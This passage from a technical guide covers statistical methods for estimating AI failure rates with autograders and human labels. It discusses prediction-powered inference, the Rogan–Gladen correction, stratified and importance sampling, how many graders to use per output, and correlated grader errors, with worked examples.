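where gᵢ is the autograder's label, which can be 0, 1 or a probability in between. The autograder's labels provide a first estimate and the human labels correct it. If people review a random 5 per cent of outputs, a passed output that a person finds unsafe adds 20 to the sum, and a flagged output that a person finds safe adds 1 − 20 = −19. On average these corrections cancel the autograder's errors, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the autograder is. A poor autograder only makes it less precise.

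Reviewing a larger share of the outputs makes the correction more precise but leaves less money for covering more outputs. The best balance depends on three numbers. V is the variance of the human labels, which is π(1 − π) if the failure rate is π. E is the mean squared difference between the autograder's labels and people's, which for yes-or-no labels is simply the share that the autograder gets wrong. The autograder's price, as a fraction of a person's, is c. If every output has the same chance of review, the best chance is

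r = √[cE / (V − E)]

as long as E is below V/(1 + c). Otherwise r is 1.

For example, an autograder might cost 1 per cent as much per label as a person. If half of all outputs are unsafe, V is 0.25, and if the autograder mislabels 5 per cent of all outputs, E is 0.05. Then r = √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20) = 0.05, so people should review 5 per cent of the outputs. With a budget that would buy 600 human labels, the autograder can label 10,000 outputs and people can review 500 of them. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if the whole budget goes to human labels.

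Now suppose that 2 per cent of outputs are harmful and the autograder is wrong on 2 per cent, which is as often as if it passed every output. V is 0.0196 and E is 0.02, so r is 1. The evaluator should drop the autograder and spend her budget on having people grade every output in a random sample. If the autograder's error rate were 1 per cent, people should review about 10 per cent of the outputs, and the same precision would cost 62 per cent as much as with people alone.

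This rule can exclude an autograder that provides useful information. The autograder in the running example is wrong on 3.2 per cent of outputs when 2.3 per cent are unsafe, so it fails the test. But 41 per cent of the outputs it flags are unsafe, compared with only 0.24 per cent of those it passes. If the evaluator uses those two probabilities as the gᵢ in place of 1 and 0, E falls from 0.032 to 0.014. Under the rule, people would then review 13 per cent of outputs, which gives the same precision as human grading alone at 74 per cent of the cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their autograders' scores before applying the rule. The adjustment requires some human labels in advance, or labels from a similar evaluation.

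An equal chance of review still spends many human labels on outputs that the autograder almost always gets right. Let uᵢ be the autograder's expected squared error on output i. The best policy that can vary between outputs is

rᵢ = min(γ√uᵢ, 1).

The chance of review is thus proportional to the typical size of the autograder's error, and people always read the most uncertain outputs if the formula reaches 1. To find γ, the evaluator tries various cut-offs τ for √uᵢ, above which people read everything. For each one, she computes

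γ = √[(c + A) / (V − B)],

up to a maximum of 1/τ. Here A is the share of outputs above the cut-off, and B is the sum of uᵢ over the outputs at or below it, divided by the total number of outputs. She keeps the cut-off with the lowest product of cost and squared error.

If gᵢ is a calibrated probability, uᵢ is gᵢ(1 − gᵢ). An output with a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe is then about five times as likely to be sent to a person as one with a 1 per cent chance. In the running example, people should read 55 per cent of the flagged outputs and 5.5 per cent of the passed ones. This cuts the cost to 29 per cent of the cost of using people alone, so for rare failures most of the saving comes from choosing which outputs people read.

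Savings on real data depend on how well the evaluator can predict the autograder's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed only about 40 per cent of the usual budget to estimate the win rate between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to within 5 percentage points, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of replies. They had set the policy using comparisons of other models. However, the expensive grader was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each pair ten times, and the cheap grader was a smaller model trained to predict its verdicts, so the result is weak evidence of how much the method would save on human labels.

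One test used human labels to check whether a system's answers were correct and backed by the documents it cited. People labelled the first 200 answers to set the policy. Reviewing at the best fixed rate and varying the chance of review both gave more precise estimates than human labels alone, but varying the chance added little over the fixed rate. A policy based on the autograder's actual errors would often have done much better, so the weakness was in the estimates of uᵢ.

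### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach is to measure the autograder's sensitivity s and specificity t, then correct the share of outputs it flags. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. If f is the flagged share, the corrected failure rate is

π = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

In the example, f is 0.05, s is 0.90 and t is 0.97, so the corrected rate is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3 per cent. This is less than half the 5 per cent that the autograder flagged. The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, t. If t were 0.96, the rate would be 1.2 per cent, and if it were 0.98, the rate would be 3.4 per cent. With t at 0.97, lowering the sensitivity, s, to 0.80 would raise the rate only to 2.6 per cent.

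The evaluator has to estimate s and t from outputs that both people and the autograder have labelled, known as calibration labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)²t(1 − t)/m₀ + π²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)².

If an autograder labels 10,000 outputs and humans label 500 random outputs to measure its error rates, the failure rate corrected for those errors has a standard error of 0.93 percentage points. More autograder labels could reduce this only to 0.90, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the autograder's specificity. Counting the failures among the same 500 human labels gives a standard error of 0.67, so ignoring the autograder is more precise here than correcting its results.

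When failures are rare, correcting an autograder's estimate of the failure rate for its errors is often no better than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction is better, assuming unlimited autograder labels. If the autograder's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the failure rate has to be between about 6 and 94 per cent. If both are 0.99, it has to be between about 1 and 99 per cent. None of the seven models they tested as autograders on Chatbot Arena met the conditions, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

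*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reached a similar result with models checking each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Even these comparisons leave out the effort of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

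The Rogan–Gladen correction wastes information because it uses the human labels only to measure the autograder. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses them to correct the estimate, through Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula with every output equally likely to be reviewed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. It also shows that a tuned version, which multiplies the autograder's contribution by a coefficient, is the most precise method possible for yes-or-no labels from a random sample. In the example, the best coefficient is about 0.4, so each flag counts less than half as much as it would in the untuned version.

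Rogan–Gladen remains useful when the calibration labels come from a different set of outputs, as long as the autograder's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. For example, an evaluator might calibrate the autograder on a collection containing many harmful outputs and then use it on ordinary traffic. Prediction-powered inference would generally be biased in this case, because it applies the autograder's average error from the calibration set, and that error changes with the failure rate.

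That assumption is risky when the evaluator compares models. Suppose a new model also fails 2.3 per cent of the time, but writes more safe answers about sensitive subjects, so the autograder's specificity falls to 0.95. It flags 7.0 per cent of the new model's outputs. If the evaluator corrects that figure using the old specificity of 0.97, she gets a failure rate of 4.5 per cent and concludes that the new model is about twice as dangerous.

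In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested autograders on biology questions. One autograder's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, where zero would mean that its labels carried no information. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models ranked the worse model higher, with a confidence interval that excluded the true order. An evaluator should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, which requires much of the human grading that sharing them would avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that allows the autograder's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

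### Splitting human labels between flagged and passed outputs

The most precise Rogan–Gladen estimate requires a particular mix of safe and unsafe outputs in the calibration set. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the ratio as

m₀ : m₁ = (1 − π)√[t(1 − t)] : π√[s(1 − s)],

which is about 24 safe outputs for each unsafe one in the example. Lee and colleagues' simpler formula gives 10 to 1. It uses the flagged share in place of the failure rate, which works well for an accurate autograder but not here, where more than half the flags are false. Either way, the evaluator doesn't know which outputs are unsafe until people have graded them. She can only choose between outputs that the autograder flagged and outputs that it passed.

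If she samples outputs according to whether the autograder flagged them, simple counting will distort her estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people grade 250 flagged outputs and 250 passed ones, and find about 104 unsafe outputs, nearly all of them flagged. Simple counting would put the autograder's sensitivity at 99 per cent and its specificity at 63 per cent, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would then give a failure rate of minus 51 per cent. Counting each label from the flagged group twice and each label from the passed group 38 times removes the distortion. But these weighted labels also give the failure rate directly, so she no longer needs the correction.

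To make that direct estimate as precise as possible, she should use Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human labels within it. That product is 500 × √(0.414 × 0.586) = 246 for the flagged group and 9,500 × √(0.0024 × 0.9976) = 467 for the passed group. Of 500 human labels, 173 should therefore go to flagged outputs and 327 to passed ones.

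| How the evaluator uses 500 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 0.67 |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | 0.93 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered, untuned | 0.82 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered, tuned | 0.54 |
| 25 flagged, 475 passed (in proportion to group size) | 0.54 |
| 250 flagged, 250 passed | 0.35 |
| 173 flagged, 327 passed (Neyman) | 0.33 |

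An equal split does nearly as well as the best one, and the evaluator can use it without knowing how often each group is unsafe. Neyman allocation is also designed only for estimating a rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that this method can slow a decision on whether to update a model, because it may assign few labels to the prompts on which the update could do the most damage.

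### Stratified and importance sampling for rare harms

Dividing outputs into groups and sampling from each one is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. If the autograder gives a score, the evaluator can use several bands of scores instead of two groups. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the evaluator estimates the failure rate in each band from human labels.

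How an evaluator divides labels among confidence bands matters more in some evaluations than in others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared three methods using 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers, about a fifth of which were wrong. When each band received the same number of labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points, because some bands contained very few answers. The error was 2.46 points when larger bands received proportionally more labels, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. When failures are rare, proportional allocation gives too few labels to the suspicious outputs, and Neyman allocation can improve on it by much more.

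In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods using existing human labels on pairs of replies and on answers from 19 question-answering systems. They recommend starting with proportional sampling from bands of autograder scores and averaging the human labels. With ten bands and labels for a quarter of the outputs, correcting the average with the autograder's scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent, since the bands had already captured most of the information. In the table, too, proportional sampling does as well as the tuned correction.

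Liu and colleagues had mixed results with more ambitious designs. Giving more labels to bands where the autograder was uncertain sometimes helped a lot, but it increased the error when the autograder was confident about outputs on which human labels varied. Setting the allocation from a first batch of human labels reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on pairs of replies. For the 19 systems, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. None of the outcomes they measured was as rare as a serious harm, so the case for proportional sampling is weaker in a safety evaluation than in their study.

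Confidence intervals are especially likely to be misleadingly narrow when harms are rare. In the example, people read 327 of the passed outputs under Neyman allocation and have a 45 per cent chance of finding no unsafe ones. If they find none, the usual formula gives the passed group a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. But at 95 per cent confidence, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.9 per cent in the group, or as many as 87 unsafe outputs, which would add 0.87 percentage points to the overall rate. The evaluator should report that upper limit.

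Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, instead of grouping outputs into bands. People then read mostly suspicious outputs, and the evaluator compensates by giving less weight to labels on outputs that were more likely to be selected. In principle, the best design would select only failures, but that would require already knowing which outputs are failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) approaches this design in stages by sampling outputs, finding where failures occur, and shifting the next sample towards similar cases.

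The main danger is a failure that the autograder scores as very safe. If that output was 100 times less likely to be selected than in a plain random sample, its label gets 100 times the normal weight and can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* limits the weights by drawing part of the sample uniformly at random. If a fifth of the sample is drawn this way, no label can get more than five times its normal weight.

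The evaluator can also use importance sampling within each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination on ordinary classifiers. For a digit-recognition model that was wrong on 1 per cent of images, the combination gave a mean squared error nine times smaller than random sampling with 100 labels. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, the scores were a poor guide to errors and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination did 1.65 times better. On another set of digits, however, the combination was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

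These methods choose among existing outputs. For very rare failures, the evaluator can also change how she generates them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples harmful replies more often than the model would normally produce them, then weights the results to estimate the normal rate. For most requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Human graders judging the replies would therefore have a tenth as many to read.

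### How many human reviews are needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human labels that the evaluator would need without an autograder, n*. Let R² be the share of the variance in human labels that the autograder's labels can predict. If the autograder labels N outputs and people review a random sample of them, Kim's variance formula implies that the number of human labels needed for the same precision is

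n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²n*/N).

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, people need to review 65 outputs when the autograder labels 2,000, or about 92 when it labels 400. Labeling more outputs with the autograder cannot reduce the number of human reviews below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

In the running example, R² is only 0.36. To estimate the failure rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, the evaluator would need about 900 human labels without the autograder and about 600 with it. If she used Neyman allocation between flagged and passed outputs instead of sampling at random, she would need about 210.

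Kim also considers dividing the outputs into groups in which the autograder is more and less reliable. With an n* of 200 and two groups of 500 outputs, where R² is 0.8 and 0.3, the best split needs 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A bad split that favours the first group needs 195 for the same precision. The best split usually saves few reviews compared with reviewing the same share of both groups. The saving is at most 12.9 per cent in Kim's examples, and barely 2 per cent when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3. But this calculation assumes that human labels vary equally in both groups. When failures are rare, labels vary far more among flagged outputs than among passed ones, so the saving in the running example is much larger.

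The evaluator has to estimate R² from a small trial. If her estimate is too high, she will plan too few human reviews and the result will be less precise than she intended. Kim suggests using a deliberately low value, or calculating the number of reviews for a range of plausible values. This precaution is especially important when the trial set contains few unsafe outputs.

### How much an autograder can save

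Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. For yes-or-no labels and a random sample, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the autograder's labels and people's, and ρ² is Kim's R². They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the autograder agrees with people no more often than the tested model succeeds, provided that it agrees at least half the time. The autograder can then save at most half of the human labels, even if it labels an unlimited number of outputs for nothing.

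In a safety evaluation, the model succeeds when its output is safe. The limit therefore applies whenever the autograder makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe outputs. As models become safer, an autograder has to become more accurate to remain equally useful. The autograder in the running example agrees with people 96.8 per cent of the time, but it makes 316 mistakes on a set with 230 unsafe outputs. With a random sample, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by only 36 per cent.

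Dorner and colleagues found that the limit generally held in practice. They calculated the largest possible savings with GPT-4 and other leading models of the time as autograders. These stayed below a factor of two except when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Using the autograder's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels increased the savings somewhat, to slightly above a factor of two in one further case. The same mathematics applies when an evaluator checks crowd workers' labels against those of specialists.

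One of the two main ways around the limit is to use a more accurate autograder. If the autograder's error rate is half the tested model's failure rate, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. If it is a tenth, the maximum saving rises to a factor of 20. Such accuracy is most plausible when recognising a failure is much easier than avoiding one, or when the evaluator has enough labelled data to train a specialised autograder.

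The second is to give some outputs a higher chance of human review than others, since the proof assumes that every output has the same chance. In the running example, Neyman allocation reduces the number of human labels by more than a factor of four with the same inaccurate autograder. Dorner and colleagues expect smaller gains from combining strata with an autograder correction. In their experiments, the combination rarely beat ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two. For rare harms, an evaluator should therefore focus first on which outputs people review, and then on improving the correction.

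### Mistakes in the human labels

Weighting also multiplies graders' mistakes. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 who reads 500 of the 9,500 passed outputs in the original design would wrongly flag about 25 safe ones. Each counts for 19 outputs, so together they add 4.7 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, when the true rate is 2.3 per cent. A larger sample would make the estimate more stable but would not reduce this bias.

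A specialist should therefore recheck her flags from the passed group first, since a mistaken label in the flagged group counts only once.

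## More graders per output or more outputs

A second label on the same output can expose a grader's mistake, but that label could have gone to another output. With 1,200 labels, an evaluator can have one person grade each of 1,200 outputs, three people grade each of 400, or a hundred people grade each of 12.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose the evaluator chooses N outputs at random and, for each one, draws K graders from a large pool. Each label is then the sum of three parts: the overall average, the amount by which graders in general rate this output above or below that average, and the amount by which this grader departs from the others. Let Vₒ be the variance of the second part (between outputs) and V_g the variance of the third (between graders). All K labels of an output share the second part, so averaging them reduces only the third. The average score over all the outputs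 therefore has variance

(Vₒ + V_g/K) / N.

If labels are the only cost and the budget covers B of them, N is B/K and the variance becomes (KVₒ + V_g)/B. The first term grows with K and the second doesn't change, so one grader per output (K = 1) is best however much graders disagree. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, 2026) prove the same point from the fact that two labels of one output share its difficulty and so are partly redundant.

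The answer can change when outputs are expensive to produce, for instance because a specialist has to write each attack or an agent has to run for hours. If preparing an output costs a and each label costs c, the budget covers B/(a + cK) outputs. The variance is then (Vₒ + V_g/K)(a + cK)/B, which is smallest at

K = √[(a/c) × (V_g/Vₒ)].

If preparing an output costs four times as much as one grading, and the variance between graders is 2.25 times the variance between outputs, the optimal K is √(4 × 2.25) = 3. Reaching the same precision would take a budget only 4 per cent larger with two graders per output and 2 per cent larger with four, but a third larger with one. The cost c should include the time a grader spends reading the output, since every additional grader has to read it too.

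To use the formula, the evaluator needs V_g/Vₒ, which she can estimate from a pilot with two labels per output. For yes-or-no labels from two graders who flag equally often, the ratio is (1 − κ)/κ, where κ is Cohen's kappa. The two graders in the first section's agreement table had a kappa of 0.31, which gives a ratio of 2.2. With a kappa of 0.7, the ratio is 0.43. A second grader is then worth paying for only if preparing an output costs more than about 4.7 times as much as a label.

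The formula accounts for random variation but not bias. In the earlier example, 4 per cent of outputs are unsafe, but graders with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flag 8.4 per cent. Averaging more of their labels only brings the estimate closer to 8.4 per cent. Taking the majority verdict of three graders who err independently lowers the expected share flagged to 4.6 per cent. With 1,200 labels and no correction for grader errors, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is 4.5 percentage points with one grader on each of 1,200 outputs, and 1.2 points with three graders on each of 400. If the evaluator knows the graders' error rates and corrects for them, one grader per output is slightly better, with a typical error of 0.9 points against 1.1. Extra graders are therefore most useful for estimating an absolute failure rate when the evaluator doesn't know how often her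 graders are wrong.

### Evidence for one label per output

Bias matters less when the aim is to find which of two systems is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how to compare two classifiers, which could be two autograders, against human labels. They assume that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the evaluator picks the classifier that matches the majority label on more outputs. They prove that, for a large enough budget, collecting a single label per output gives the evaluator the best chance of picking the better classifier.

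The argument is easiest to follow with three labels per output. If a grader is right with probability q, taking the majority label multiplies the better classifier's expected lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many outputs, with one label each, reduces the random error in the lead by a factor of √3, about 1.73, so it does more to separate the two classifiers.

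Suppose two autograders are right on 80 and 85 per cent of outputs, human graders are right 80 per cent of the time, and all of them err independently. An evaluator who collects one label on each of 1,500 outputs picks the better autograder about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent if she collects three labels on each of 500 outputs. The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also computed exact probabilities for nearly five billion smaller cases and consistently found one label per output best.

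The result may not hold if graders make more mistakes on the outputs where the better classifier is right. This could happen if the worse autograder has learned to copy the graders' errors. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for evaluators who need a precise error rate or who pay a lot for each unlabelled output. They recommend starting with a small pilot that collects several labels per output, to improve the instructions and the choice of graders, and then collecting one label per output.

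*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) supports the same advice for ranking models by the quality of their outputs. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation of 181 documents, with 15 sets of translations into German and 13 into Chinese. The researchers then simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing from these labels, and measured how often a second study agreed with every statistically significant difference in the first. Studies with one translator per document consistently agreed more often than studies with two translators per document and half as many documents.

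They also found that giving one translator all the translations of the same document roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning translations without restriction. This supports the earlier advice to have each grader read every model's responses to the same prompts. However, the translators were experienced, and the researchers warn that less expert graders may need a different plan. An evaluator who collects one label per output still needs a small shared set of outputs to compare her graders.

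### Evidence for many labels per output

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated graders and two models, using distributions fitted to real labels. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the graders' labels, and the other's were slightly distorted. The researchers then calculated p-values, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.

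Mean absolute error is the average gap between a model's mean answer and the graders' mean label. For a fixed number of labels, using as many as 100 per item made the difference between models easier to detect on this measure. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 graders per item. More items and fewer graders per item worked better when the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to the graders. A small change in an item's score alters the mean absolute error but often doesn't change which model is closer on that item, so extra labels per item do less to stabilize the count.

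In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categorical labels. One of their simulations used distributions fitted to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people labelled for safety. For each measure, they found the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the number of graders per conversation that worked best at that budget.

| Measure | Total labels | Best number of graders by p-value | Best number by width of confidence interval |
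|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversations on which each model is closer to graders | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Total variation | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |

The last two measures compare how often a model gives each answer with how often graders do. Total variation adds up the differences between these shares, while KL divergence penalises a model heavily for rarely giving an answer that graders often give. Both measure how well the model reproduces the graders' disagreement. Accuracy ignores that disagreement because it uses only the most common label for each conversation, which is why one label can be enough.

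Single labels can mislead on the first kind of measure. Suppose 60 per cent of graders would flag each of a set of outputs. Autograder A gives a probability of 0.6 that a grader will flag each one, which is exactly right, and autograder B gives 1. With one label per output, A's average absolute error is 0.48 and B's is 0.40, so B appears more accurate however many outputs the evaluator collects. With two labels per output, A's error falls to 0.29, while B's stays at 0.40.

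The evaluator could also keep single labels and change the measure. With squared error, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.40 from one label per output. Grader disagreement adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the difference between them. That difference also depends linearly on the labels, so the variance formula applies and K = 1 is again best if labels are the only cost. She needs many graders per output if she wants to know how divided people are about each particular output. If people are evenly split, the estimated share on each side has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten graders and 5 with 100.

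The very high numbers in the table also depend on how the simulations work. With 300 graders, 1,000 labels cover only three conversations. That can be enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers contain the same proportion of random noise in every conversation. A real model may behave well on most subjects and badly on one, and three conversations would probably miss the bad one. K is also the number of answers from each model as well as the number of graders, so some of the benefit of a higher K may come from sampling the models more often, which requires no graders. Pandita and colleagues did not test other kinds of noise, and could not afford to collect new labels to check their recommendations.

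### When the same graders read everything

These simulations treat every label as if it came from a new grader. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling the real DICES labels in two ways. In the first, each conversation had a separately drawn set of graders. In the second, one set of graders was drawn for all the conversations, so someone who was harsh on one was likely to be harsh on the next.

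With 1,000 labels and mean absolute error as the measure, the best number of graders per conversation rose from 40 to 100, so the best number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. The true optimum could be above 100 graders, which was the highest number tested. On a set of social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, allowing for graders' habits raised the best number of graders per comment from 9 to 20 and doubled the number of labels needed.

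The variance formula shows why habits matter. If the same K graders read all N outputs, their differences in harshness do not average out as N grows. Let Vₕ be the variance in harshness and Vₑ the remaining variance between graders. The average score has variance

Vₒ/N + Vₕ/K + Vₑ/(NK).

For a fixed number of labels B, this is smallest at K = √(B × Vₕ/Vₒ). If B is 1,000 and the variance in grader harshness (Vₕ) is a tenth of the variance between outputs (Vₒ), the best plan is for ten graders to read the same 100 outputs.

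But an evaluator can use many graders without having each of them read every output. She could ask 100 people to label ten different outputs each, with one label per output. The first two terms would then fall to a tenth of their previous total, and the last would stay the same. In the DICES experiment, everyone in the sample labelled every conversation, so we can't tell from the result whether the benefit came from more graders in total or more per conversation. Under the formula, a large pool with single labels is better for estimating an average failure rate.

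The choice of simulation affects the best number of graders per output even when the measure is simple accuracy. The 2025 study found that one grader per DICES conversation was best with 1,000 labels, while the 2026 study found that 40 were best with 5,000 labels, whether or not it tracked graders' habits. Evaluators should therefore not adopt either study's number. They can run a pilot with several labels per output, simulate the measure they intend to report, and make sure the simulated models fail unevenly across subjects, as real models do.

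### Moving labels between models

An evaluator ranking many models can also choose how many outputs to grade from each. If she only wants to identify the safest few, carefully grading the clearly worse models wastes labels. Zouhar and colleagues describe a simple way to shift the effort during the evaluation.

1. Graders score every model on the same few prompts. The researchers used five.
2. The evaluator ranks the models by their average scores so far.
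3. She draws a model at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank, and has a grader score it on the next prompt on a shared list that it has not yet had.
4. She updates the ranking and repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

With four models and a settled ranking, the first gets 48 per cent of the remaining labels and the others get 24, 16 and 12 per cent. These shares suit an evaluator who weights the model in position r by 1/r². If model m has weight wₘ and gets nₘ labels, and scores vary equally for all models, the weighted sum of the variances of the models' mean scores is proportional to Σ wₘ/nₘ. For a fixed total number of labels, this sum is smallest when nₘ is proportional to √wₘ. An evaluator who weights every position equally should therefore give every model the same number of labels.

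The 1/rank rule doesn't account for the gaps between scores, so it may keep assigning labels to a top-ranked model that is already well ahead. Zouhar and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses the model whose next label would most increase confidence in the ranking. This rule gives more labels to models with similar scores and to models that enter the evaluation late.

They replayed both rules on human scores from 37 translation competitions, with an average of 15 models each. They measured the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, giving most weight to the top places. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.924 when every model got the same number of labels, 0.951 with the 1/rank rule and 0.950 with the confidence rule. A method that could look up the true ranking at each step also reached 0.951. The organisers of the 2026 competition at WMT, an annual machine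 translation conference, have since used dynamic sampling with live graders.

The order of the prompts matters because the models receive different numbers of them. When the easiest prompts came first, the 1/rank rule did worse than equal allocation (0.849 against 0.873) because the leading models went on to harder prompts, which lowered their averages. Estimating each prompt's difficulty and predicting the missing scores raised the 1/rank rule's result to 0.903. Putting the prompts in random order avoids most of the problem.

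Safety evaluations need more than five prompts in the first stage. A model that fails 4 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of passing all five, and one that fails 6 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance, so the early ranking would be mostly luck. Even with perfect labels, separating those two models by two standard errors takes about 950 outputs from each if their failures are unrelated. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous model rather than the safest should also reverse the ranking, so that the worst models get the most labels.

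Moving labels this way makes each model's estimated failure rate less reliable. When the safest models get the most labels, a model that fails early by bad luck gets fewer afterwards, so its estimated failure rate tends to stay too high. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that graders may change their standards as they see more outputs from the best models. An evaluator who plans to publish a failure rate for every model should set aside an equal number of randomly chosen outputs from each and calculate the published rates from those alone.

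## Mistakes that graders share

Graders can correct one another only when they make different mistakes. If every grader is wrong on the same 10 per cent of outputs, a majority vote will have an error rate of at least 10 per cent, however many graders vote.

The five independent graders in the earlier example, who each err 20 per cent of the time, reach a wrong majority on 5.8 per cent of outputs. Suppose instead that half of each grader's mistakes fall on the same 10 per cent of outputs, which everyone gets wrong, and the other half are independent. The majority is then wrong on 11 per cent of outputs, and another hundred graders would reduce that only to 10 per cent.

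Shared mistakes also make agreement a misleading sign of accuracy. In this example, all five graders agree on 60 per cent of outputs and are wrong on 17 per cent of those. When they disagree, the majority is wrong only 2.6 per cent of the time. An evaluator who pays an expert to settle disagreements would therefore be rechecking the verdicts most likely to be right.

### What a correlated label is worth

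If the errors of any two graders have an average correlation of ρ, the votes of n graders vary as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. It also proves that the error rate of a very large panel equals the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example above, the correlation is 0.44, so five graders are worth 1.8 and no panel is worth more than 2.25.

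*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. Using models from different developers helped little, and the Dawid–Skene algorithm was slightly less accurate than majority vote. A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

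People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, an unlimited number of people would be worth between 6 and 12. But the reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people, so the estimate leaves out mistakes that most people make, which are the ones that matter most here.

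### Outputs beyond the graders' knowledge

Graders who lack the knowledge to judge an output may all miss the same fault. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared non-experts with an autograder based on GPT-4.1. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology scored 48 answers to specialist questions. Their scores differed from the mean score of three doctoral-level biologists by an average of 18.7 per cent of the scale, and the autograder's differed by 13.4 per cent. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. On school essays, the autograder's error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants, a statistically significant difference.

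Each task had only three graders, so the results may reflect those individuals more than non-experts in general. The graders also could not search the web, and their average error doesn't show whether the three made the same mistakes. But the autograder cost less than a thousandth as much, so an evaluator who cannot afford a specialist shouldn't assume that a non-expert is the next best choice.

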